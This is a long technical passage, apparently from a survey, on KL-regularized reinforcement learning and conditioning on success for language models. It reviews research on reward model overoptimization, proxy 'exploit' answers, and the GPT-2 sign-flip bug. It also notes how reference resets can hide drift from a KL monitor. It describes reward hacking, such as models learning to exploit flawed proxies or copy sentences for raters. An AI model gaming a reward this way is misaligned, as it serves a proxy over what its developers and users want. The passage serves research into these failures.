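Conservative Q-Learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and ESPER is the researchers' own fix. The Decision Transformer's Connect Four figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives its average as at most 0.2. On 2048, training the Decision Transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its performance.

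Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. ESPER is a method for finding such goals. It learns to sort the records into clusters so that knowing a record's cluster doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each record with the average reward of its cluster, so that wins and losses from the same gamble get the same label. Conditioning a policy on a high label therefore means asking for a good average instead of a good result. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to the settings an engineer chooses.

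Researchers initially missed this weakness because the usual benchmarks, simulated robots and Atari games, involve little randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that return-conditioning finds the best policy only under stricter assumptions than value-based methods need, including nearly deterministic dynamics and data that cover expert behaviour.

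### How the definition of success matters

Some kinds of conditioning on success work even when outcomes depend on luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of "success" equal to the rescaled reward, whereas Levine's optimality variable uses an exponential. The probability of success after an action is then proportional to the action's expected reward, so conditioning no longer favors gambles.

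In the example, dividing the rewards by 10 gives the safe action a success probability of 0.3 and the gamble 0.1. Conditioning on success lowers the probability of choosing the gamble from 50% to 25% and raises the average reward from 2 to 2.5. The dice rolls in the successful records are still lucky, but the luck no longer distorts the comparison between the actions.

Russo proves that exact conditioning of this kind never lowers the average reward. For a single choice, the proportional gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. In the example, that is 0.01/0.04, which matches the 25% found above. The spread of success rates determines how far the policy moves, so no engineer sets a temperature. But the policy may move very little. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, conditioning raises the overall success rate from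 50% to 50.005%, only a hundredth of the available improvement.

Engineers often get a larger step by counting a record as a success when its reward exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the safe action always succeeds and the gamble succeeds one time in ten, so the agent gambles 9% of the time and averages a reward of 2.8. With a threshold of 5, only the gamble can succeed, so the agent always gambles. Russo finds the same pattern with a hundred actions, one of which reliably gives a reward of about 0.9 while the rest average 0.5 but vary widely. Raising the threshold helps at first, then starts to favor the volatile actions, and eventually makes the agent do worse than before.

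When a task takes many steps, successful records also over-represent situations that good luck produced, and a policy that imitates the recorded actions cannot recreate that luck. The policy may therefore be trained most on situations it will rarely encounter. Russo's bound on the resulting error grows with this mismatch. The mismatch disappears when the dynamics are deterministic, as they are when a model writes text without outside input.

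### What the agent doesn't know

When an agent rolls dice, it knows the odds, and the outcome varies from roll to roll. An agent may also not know a fact that never varies, such as whether an untried action is good. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the usual posterior does not account for this ignorance, even with the dynamics held fixed.

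Their simplest problem has N actions, which the agent can try over many rounds. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent starts out thinking the two equally likely. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. A sensible agent tries action 2 once, then keeps it if the reward is 2 and otherwise switches to action 1 for good. Compared with always taking action 1, the agent gains 1 in every round if action 2 is good and loses 3 once if it is bad, so the test is worthwhile on average when there are more than three rounds.

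The standard inference agent replaces the unknown reward with its average, which is 0, and weights each action by exp(average reward/β). With 100 actions, it tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds when β = 1 and about once in 2.2 million rounds when β = 0.1. Even with infinite β, which makes every action equally likely, it tries action 2 only once in 100 rounds. These probabilities would be the same if action 2 were known to pay 0, and they do not depend on how many rounds remain.

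O'Donoghue and his co-authors compare methods by regret, the total reward lost relative to always choosing the best action. The ideal strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and does what would be best there, has a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm derived from control as inference, grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

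Their remedy, K-learning, averages exp(value/β) over the agent's beliefs about an action's value. This is the formula that made the first agent gamble, now applied to ignorance. At β = 1 it makes action 2 worth 1.3, more than any of the known actions, and at β = 0.1 the agent tries it 99% of the time. Optimism is useful here because one trial settles the question for all later rounds, whereas a lucky roll says nothing about the next. In the practical algorithm, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks each time the agent tries the action. (Active inference has its own term for seeking information.)

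This advantage assumes that the agent can survive the bad outcomes of its exploration. If the bad version of action 2 gave a reward of −1,000, the average of the exponentials would barely change, and a K-learning agent would still try it. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the standard algorithms perform very well on problems where exploration is not the main difficulty.

### The 2023 correction

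*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the invented optimality variable with a real unknown, namely whether the best policy would pass through a given state and take a given action there. The agent's beliefs about the environment then determine the probability of optimality, so the method doesn't need to assume an exponential form for it.

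They illustrate the difference with a row of states. In each state, the agent can move right for a tiny penalty or leave with zero reward. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The best plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way to the end, but soft Q-learning chooses randomly between moving and leaving in every state. With 20 states, it must make 19 consecutive moves right to reach the end, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

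Choosing the action that is most likely to be best at each state does no better, because the odds are always even. The correct posterior also conditions on the agent's earlier moves being optimal. If its earlier moves to the right were optimal, the last state must give a reward of 1, so the agent should continue. An agent that follows this posterior reaches the end in two attempts on average.

The exact calculation is intractable for most problems, so the authors approximate it with a method called VAPOR. It gives every combination of state and action its own temperature:

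τ = σ/√(−2·log λ)

where σ measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward and λ is the probability that its plan assigns to that combination. VAPOR also adds a bonus for uncertain rewards. On DeepSea, a grid where only an unbroken series of moves to the right earns the prize, it learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched the peak score of a comparable agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many frames.

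In the formula, temperature depends on uncertainty, so it falls as the agent learns, whereas a fixed β keeps it constant. Suppose the agent in the problem with 100 actions has learned for certain that action 2 pays 2, more than any other action. At β = 1, the standard agent still chooses it less than 3% of the time. Tarbouriech and colleagues note that in the simplified version of VAPOR, the randomness and the bonus both vanish when the uncertainty does, which leaves an ordinary reward maximizer.

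Better inference about the environment can therefore make an agent less mild. If action 2 were an exploit with a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of −5, one trial would remove all the uncertainty that VAPOR tracks, and the agent would choose the exploit from then on. The agent with a fixed β of 1 would choose it rarely, but only because the many other actions together have most of the probability. Neither agent has beliefs about whether the reward measures what its designers wanted, so the randomness that β produces does not reflect uncertainty about that.

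## A predictor retrained on its own successful behaviour

An agent can also misjudge its own later behaviour. Suppose engineers train a model to predict the moves of many players in a game, then turn it into an agent by having it take the moves it predicts for a player who succeeds. At each step, the model estimates how common each move is among games that ended well. How those games ended depended on the players' later moves, but the agent will play better than they did, because it conditions on success again at every step. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The mismatch makes the agent weaker than an optimizer, which can look like mildness, but the weakness fades when engineers retrain the model on its own successes.

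### The mountain race

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates the problem with a race in which a runner makes two choices. The runner first chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which then forks. One branch of the ridge trail leads to certain success, and the other ends in a chasm. Both branches of the forest trail lead to success with probability 3/4. The prior chooses each branch half of the time at every fork.

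Under the prior, half of the runners on the ridge succeed, and so do three quarters of those in the forest. The ridge's share of the successful runs is therefore

(1/2)/(1/2 + 3/4) = 40%

An agent conditioned on success takes the ridge 40% of the time. When it does, it always chooses the right branch, because no successful run includes the chasm. The ridge would therefore guarantee this agent success, but it still usually picks the forest. It wins 85% of its races, compared with 62.5% for the prior and 100% for an optimizer.

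If the agent took its own later behaviour into account, it would weight the ridge by 1 and the forest by 3/4, and choose the ridge 57% of the time. Karwowski and Douglas call such a policy coherent and point out that a coherent policy is not necessarily optimal. The rest of the gap, from 57% to 100%, is due to the temperature.

The KL-regularized objective gives the same 40%. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability of success, and let β be 1. The ridge then has a reward of 0, but choosing the right branch every time incurs a KL penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forest has a reward of log(3/4), or −0.29, and no further penalty, because either branch will do. The exponentials of −0.69 and −0.29 are 1/2 and 3/4, the same weights as before. The apparent forecasting mistake is therefore equivalent to the ordinary KL penalty for leaving the prior, so we should not count incoherence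 as an extra source of mildness.

### Caution about long plans

The effect grows with the number of correct choices a plan requires. In another game, from Douglas and colleagues, the agent plays a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Only a quarter of the random players who start with a diamond win. An agent conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would win every game it started that way. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the predictions about the random players are already correct.

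Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might preserve this limitation on purpose. They could construct training data that leads a model to simulate agents with mistaken beliefs about which complex sequences of actions they can complete. This might obstruct a harmful plan that needs twenty unusual steps, but because the obstruction depends on the number of unusual steps, it wouldn't prevent a harmful act that takes one ordinary step. The obstruction would also weaken with each round of retraining.

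### Why retraining lowers the temperature

Suppose the engineers now train the model on its own successful races and condition it on success again. The ridge starts this round with a probability of 0.40 and always succeeds. The forest starts with 0.60 and succeeds three quarters of the time, for a product of 0.45. The ridge's new share is 0.40/0.85, or 47%. Every further round multiplies the odds of the forest by 3/4, so after n rounds the probability of the ridge is

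1/(1 + 2·0.75ⁿ)

Karwowski and Douglas calculate only the first round of this example. The later rows below are arithmetic from their setup.

| Rounds of conditioning | Takes the ridge | Wins the race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 47% | 87% |
| 4 | 61% | 90% |
| 8 | 83% | 96% |
| 16 | 98% | 99.5% |

For a single choice, the general result takes two lines. The first round of conditioning gives a policy π₁(x) proportional to π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β). If π₁ becomes the prior for the next round, the exponential enters a second time, and after n rounds

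πₙ(x) ∝ π0(x)·exp(n·r(x)/β)

This is the target distribution for the original prior at a temperature of β/n. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the same holds over many steps when the outcome of every action is certain. They also show that retraining is equivalent to keeping the prior fixed and adding the logarithm of the latest posterior to the original reward before each round. The same sequence of policies can therefore result from repeatedly imitating successes, lowering the temperature or changing the reward.

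Douglas and colleagues prove that if the prior gives every action some probability in every state, the sequence of policies converges to an optimal one, meaning that no other policy is more likely to succeed. Standard language models meet this condition on the prior.

A low prior probability delays convergence only in proportion to the logarithm of the plan's rarity, and the KL penalty is proportional to the same logarithm. If the ridge required twenty correct turns in a row, which the prior would make about once in a million attempts, the ridge would overtake the forest after about 48 rounds.

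### Retraining when outcomes involve chance

Retraining and lowering the temperature can give different results when the environment is random. In a counterexample from Karwowski and Douglas, each of two actions leads to either a poor state, where the chance of success is 1/3, or a good state, where it is 2/3. The first action reaches the good state a quarter of the time and the second reaches it half of the time, so their overall success rates are 5/12 and 1/2. Two rounds of retraining square these overall rates, which gives the first action a probability of 25/61, or 41.0%. Halving the temperature squares the chance of success in each state before averaging, which gives the first action a probability of 7/17, or 41.2%.

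Retraining and cooling give nearly the same result after two rounds, but their limits differ. With enough retraining, the agent always takes the second action. With enough cooling, it takes the second action only two thirds of the time, because at low temperatures only the good state matters and the second action reaches it twice as often. Cooling the literal posterior therefore favours lucky outcomes more strongly than retraining does.

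Karwowski and Douglas claim that average reward still never falls from one round to the next. Their proof shows this for the probability of success, which equals average reward only if reward is defined as that probability. Under Levine's exponential definition, the gamble from the previous section is a counterexample, because one round of conditioning roughly halves the average reward. Further rounds make the agent even more likely to gamble.

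### Tests on small games

The experiments in these two papers are on toy problems. Douglas and colleagues trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it twice on its own games. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. The divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned models, which measures incoherence, fell from 4.5 to 4.0 nats and then rose to 4.6. This is compatible with the theory, which requires incoherence to vanish only in the limit.

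Another test used a padlock to study a related error called auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence of knowledge it lacks. The training data came from experts who knew a 15-bit code, but the model could learn only the ten bits that never changed. After guessing the other five, it predicted that the lock would open, because it always had for the experts. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts corrected these predictions much more than it improved the guesses. The researchers' measure of the error fell from 1.39 to 0.18 nats, while the rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

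Karwowski and Douglas tested their theorems only in toy simulations. They also cite large-scale experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the action that looks best if later actions are random is also best if later actions are optimal. The mountain race doesn't meet this condition. Karwowski and Douglas take the finding as a sign that practical algorithms behave somewhat like a predictor conditioned on success, but they leave the exact connection to future work.

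### Resetting the reference policy

Developers of language models sometimes repeat the conditioning step without describing it that way. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs, the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective, so the model stops improving. Some developers have responded by removing the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* keeps it but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained, which resets the penalty to nearly zero.

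If training reaches the optimum before each reset, each reset starts another round of conditioning, so after n rounds the target is the one for the original prior with β/n in place of β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula. Even if an engineer never changes β, the temperature relative to the original model falls with each round.

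In the three-answer example at β = 1, the exploit's probability is 0.6% after one round, 3.2% after two, 32% after four and 99.6% after ten. True value peaks early and is slightly negative by the third round. The limit on how much more probable any behaviour can become also compounds with each round. The policy's total distance from the original model reaches 6.9 nats, but no single round moves it more than 0.2 nats from that round's reference, so an engineer who monitors only the KL penalty in the training objective would see nothing unusual.

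This cooling is an advantage when the reward measures the right thing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a penalty for departing from a fixed base model is either too weak to preserve the model's range of good answers or so strong that it limits improvement. The paper proves that with resets, the policy can converge to an optimum and still preserve that range, if training solves each round accurately enough. But when the reward is a flawed proxy, the optimum that the policy converges to is the exploit.

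### Whether overoptimization grew in practice

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets while keeping the reward model fixed, which is the case the formula describes. They compared resets with an ordinary KL penalty on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for true value and labelled the proxy's training data. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

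| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did not worsen overoptimization here, and they clearly improved the gold score for three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets, although the formula implies that a suitably low β should have the same optimum. The trained models therefore can't all have been at the optimum of their objectives. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training took. When they continued training after the proxy reward had levelled off, the model reached parameters where small changes made little difference to reward, and the proxy became more accurate on the model's outputs.

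The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Three sizes of Qwen model scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with the ordinary penalty. The researchers also stopped these runs early based on the win rate during training, which would tend to hide any late decline.

In iterated RLHF, developers train a new reward model on new human comparisons of the latest model's outputs before fine-tuning again. The formula for repeated cooling doesn't apply directly, because the new reward model may correct errors that earlier rounds exploited. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) predicted that, for a given total distance from the original model, dividing the training into k such rounds would raise true value by an amount proportional to log k. The prediction assumed that each new reward model would be as robust as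 the first.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small Pythia model, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. In the best setup, they restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round and trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains diminished after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

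When they instead continued from the latest policy, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that selected comparisons the same way but restarted from the original model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to find better answers.

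Their experiment does not isolate the effect of gradual cooling. With β at 0.0001, the penalty was already very weak in the first round, so much of the damage may have come from starting each round with a policy that had learned to exploit the previous reward model. Restarting avoids both problems, because the new policy starts without learned exploits and its target is again one round of conditioning away from the original prior, at the full β. But as Wolf and colleagues note, the model then cannot build on the improvements from earlier rounds.

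## Optimizing language models against flawed learned rewards

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a coding mistake at OpenAI that led a language model to write fluent text of the kind its raters liked least. The researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons and a KL penalty. After the mistake, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only after the run had finished.

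### Which signs the bug flipped

The intended training reward for a text x was

R(x) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π0(x))

The usual KL-regularized objective is the average of r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π0(x)). The paper reports that a bug introduced by a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. If each term had changed sign once, training would have maximized −r(x) + β·log(π(x)/π0(x)), which rewards departure from the prior. The best policy would then be to always produce the same low-scoring text that was very improbable under the prior, which in practice means gibberish. Yet the researchers describe the model as still regularized towards natural language.

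Their account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Flipping R turns the penalty into a bonus, which would explain why they say that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text. A second flip of the penalty restores its usual effect, so that training maximizes

E[−r(x)] − β·KL(π, π0)

The paper gives no algebra, but this reading fits the fluent output. Under it, the target distribution is π0(x)·exp(−r(x)/β)/Z, which is still an exact Bayesian posterior, but conditioned on failure. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write such text.

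Gibberish incurs the penalty at every token (a word or part of a word), but a change of subject incurs most of its penalty once. The continuations were 24 tokens long. If the prior gives each token of some text a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always writes that text has a divergence of 24 × 6.9, or 166 nats. In their ordinary sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep the divergence at about 10 nats. A policy with that divergence can write only in a genre that makes up one in 22,000 of the prior's continuations, and still write as fluently as the prior.

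The same paper reports a subtler reward error. Models trained to summarize Reddit posts and news articles learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and 98% of the sentences in their news summaries were copies. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news. Copying did improve accuracy, as 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before training. But the researchers concluded that the raters, who could check for copying quickly, were not judging quality as the researchers had intended. The KL penalty gave little protection because the original model already copied some of the time.

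### Gold scores and proxy scores

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with ratings from a gold reward model, as in the retraining experiments described earlier. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

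They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without an explicit KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

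Best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. (The paper calls them α and β, but they are unrelated to the temperature.) According to these formulas, best-of-n loses all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

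Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined later and less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller model's. Drawing on the Bayesian view of Korbak and colleagues, Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be because a larger model is a better prior.

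The experiment needs the gold model, but relying on it limits what the experiment can show. The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may be correlated in ways that a human's and a model's are not. The setup also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want, such as the preference for copied summaries.

### How far best-of-n moves from the prior

The divergence of best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Rank all the prior's answers by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of the prior that scores below a given answer. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Under best-of-n, the average of log u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of this factor is

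KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The factor never exceeds n, so no answer can become more than n times as probable as it was under the prior.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas the posterior π* also depends on how large the differences in reward are. In the three-answer example from the first section, this makes a large difference:

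| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, β = 0.3 | 20% | 62% | 18% | 0.97 | −0.26 | 1.8 |
| Best of 30 | 4% | 93% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| Best of 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 63% | 1.63 | −2.8 | 4.6 |

The divergences for best-of-n are lower than the formula gives because many answers tie. The posterior at β = 0.3 and the best of 30 have similar proxy rewards and divergences, but one does harm on average and the other is close to ideal.

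Best-of-n does not always have this advantage. When Gao and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly, while a large one may not affect reward.

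### Why the penalty acted like early stopping

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the model scored higher on the proxy at any given divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original. The penalty stopped that movement sooner, much as ending training early would have. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

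The theory predicts something similar. The posterior π* has the highest proxy reward of all policies with the same divergence from the prior. A penalty that brings training closer to π* should therefore raise the proxy score at that divergence, but the formula gives no reason to expect true value to rise as well.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty. Suppose that unpenalized training raises the logarithm of each answer's probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After time t, the policy is π0(x)·exp(t·r(x))/Z, which is the posterior at β = 1/t. In this idealized case, training without a penalty passes through the same sequence of policies as gradually lowering the temperature β. The prior and the reward determine which errors the policies in this sequence make, and the penalty determines which policy training stops at.

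Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the gap between proxy and gold scores. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. A decline in the gold score requires another cause, such as a relationship that holds in the training data but fails outside it. For example, longer answers may be better among the reward model's training examples but become worse beyond a certain length. A KL penalty can keep the language model among familiar answers, where such a relationship still holds, but it does not reveal which relationship will fail.

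### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the posterior to get r(x) = β·log(π(x)/π0(x)) plus a constant. The language model's own probabilities therefore define an implicit reward, and DPO adjusts them until this reward predicts which answer in each pair people preferred. The constant cancels because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

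In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts, using three sizes of Pythia model, seven values of β, and GPT-4 as the judge. As the trained model diverged further from the original, GPT-4 preferred its summaries more often at first and then less often. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning results also fitted these well, though a quadratic in d was about as accurate. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

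Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a summary explained more of its implicit reward when the KL budget was small or the model was weak, so a tighter budget did not make the models ignore spurious features. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest features available. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the overoptimization.

They attribute the problem partly to missing data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and raters have compared A with B twice, preferring each once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so with a uniform prior, a policy that gives A and B 50% each fits the data perfectly. So does a policy that gives them 1% each and 98% to C, which nobody has rated. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but with so few comparisons, the loss does not enforce that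 penalty on C. Calling the trained model a posterior would therefore assume that it gives C the right probability, which the data do not determine.

### Setting the temperature with true answers

If the best temperature depends on how accurate the reward is, an engineer could measure the accuracy first. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this without retraining the language model. They sample from

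π0(x)^α·exp(w·r(x))/Z

where w is the weight on the reward, equal to 1/β in the standard posterior. The new exponent α "tempers" the prior. Values above 1 sharpen it towards its most probable answers, and α = 0 removes its influence. A small set of examples with known true rewards determines both α and w.

One experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images. Each question had at most five options, so the researchers could calculate the target distribution exactly, and any failure had to come from the target itself. They combined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, with artificial proxy rewards of varying accuracy. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled answers and 66.1% when it chose the most probable one. Following the proxy alone gave exactly the proxy's accuracy, however low. The calibrated combination generally did better than either, and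 its accuracy fell towards that of the model alone when the proxy was poor.

Below a proxy accuracy of about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best w was negative, because a sufficiently bad proxy is evidence against the answers it recommends. Two hundred questions with known answers were enough to detect a reward that favored wrong answers. HedgeTune, a 2025 method by Khalaf and colleagues, is essentially the special case in which α stays at 1 and w cannot be negative, so with such a proxy it can only set w to zero and return to the prior.

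Exact sampling is impractical when the set of possible answers is large. A common approximation is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(w·r(x)). Wang and colleagues used an extension of it to combine the judgements of four small language models on school mathematics problems. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidate answers, accuracy averaged 43.7% for single samples, 59.4% for the strongest version of ordinary best-of-n, and 62.8% for choosing the answer with the highest calibrated score. When the much stronger Phi-3.5 generated them, the calibrated method gained less than three points and did no better than best-of-n.

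Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the paper's simplified statistical model, if the errors of equally good models have a correlation of 0.5, combining any number of them can do no better than combining two models with independent errors. The experiments also used only questions with checkable answers. Much of the protection came from the calibration data, which showed how far to trust the reward. An engineer with only human ratings, which have the flaws described above, could calibrate the weights to the wrong standard.

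### Which reward errors the penalty insures against

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger case for the penalty. It shows that an agent that maximizes a regularized reward behaves as if an adversary were changing the rewards, within limits, to make its policy do as badly as possible. The agent hedges by spreading its choices. Under any change within those limits, its average reward is at least as high as its regularized score on the original reward.

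To see which errors fall within the limits, let Δ(x) be the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the true value of x, and let E0 be the average over the prior. The same mathematics gives, for any policy,

E[true value] ≥ J(π) − β·log E0[exp(Δ(x)/β)]

If the average of exp(Δ/β) is at most one, the true value is at least the regularized score J. Otherwise, the lower bound falls below J by the size of the last term.

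A large error in the proxy may hardly matter if the behaviour is rare under the prior. In the three-answer example, the proxy overstates the exploit's value by 7. At β = 1, if the prior gives the exploit one chance in a million, it adds 0.001 to the average, and the theorem guarantees that the posterior's true value is at least about 0.16. At one chance in a thousand, the exploit adds 1.1, and the guaranteed value falls to −0.58. The true value is still 0.20, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is positive. As a rough rule, the penalty protects against overstating the value of a single behaviour by less than β log(1/p), where p is the behaviour's prior probability.

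The prior does not discount errors in the reward for common behaviour, such as the raters' preference for copied summaries or, in an extreme case, a reward with the wrong sign. When errors are small relative to β and average to zero under the prior, the last term is about their variance divided by 2β, so halving the temperature doubles the loss. Brekelmans and colleagues also find that stronger regularization increases robustness to changes in reward, correcting an impression from earlier work that it might reduce it. The increase is what one would expect if the penalty is a form of insurance. However, stronger regularization lowers the score when the reward is right.

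### Penalizing rarity more heavily

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of a behaviour's rarity, and Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is too weak to prevent overoptimization. They recommend the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π, π0) = Σ π(x)²/π0(x) − 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π(x)/π0(x) and subtracts one, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. A policy that always chooses a behaviour with a prior probability of one in a thousand has a chi-squared divergence of 999. If the prior probability is one in a million, the chi-squared divergence rises to 999,999, but the KL divergence only doubles.

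The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each prior probability by a factor that rises linearly with reward, and gives probability zero to behaviour whose reward is too low. In the three-answer example with a penalty weight of 0.05, the agent chooses the good answer 98% of the time and the exploit 2%. The proxy reward is 1.02 and the true value is 0.88. Under the KL posterior at β = 0.3, the proxy reward is slightly lower, but the agent chooses the exploit 18% of the time. The chi-squared penalty also fails if it is weak enough. At a weight of 0.001, the agent chooses the exploit about half the time.

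This policy is close to the result of another kind of inference. Russo's version of conditioning on success makes the probability of success proportional to reward, so it also multiplies prior probabilities by a linear factor. KL is therefore the matching penalty because Levine defines success with an exponential. An engineer who used a linear definition would still be doing Bayesian inference, but the target would be less sensitive to extreme rewards.

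The chi-squared divergence also gives a simpler guarantee. Moving from the prior to a policy π can raise the average overstatement by at most

√(χ²(π, π0)·Var0(Δ))

where Var0 is the variance under the prior. For the policy with a penalty weight of 0.05, this guarantees a true value of at least 0.35, well above the prior's 0.094. Unlike the guarantee for KL, it does not involve the average of an exponential, which can be infinite when errors have heavy tails.

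*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps. Under its definition of the problem, optimizing a proxy with the chi-squared penalty applied to the occupancy measure improves the unknown true reward. The occupancy measure records how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. Ordinary penalties compare only the choice of action in each state, so they can miss small changes in action that lead an agent to very different situations. In several benchmark environments known for reward hacking, penalizing changes in occupancy led to better true reward than penalizing changes in action. The chi-squared occupancy penalty often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the penalty's weight.

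Huang and colleagues apply the idea to language models with χPO, a one-line change to DPO. They prove that its performance depends on how well the comparison data cover the policy one hopes to learn, whereas weaker guarantees require the data to cover every policy that training might reach. The proof addresses errors caused by limited data, but if raters consistently reward the wrong thing, more of the same data will only teach the model their preference more accurately.

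### Using inference to find bad outputs

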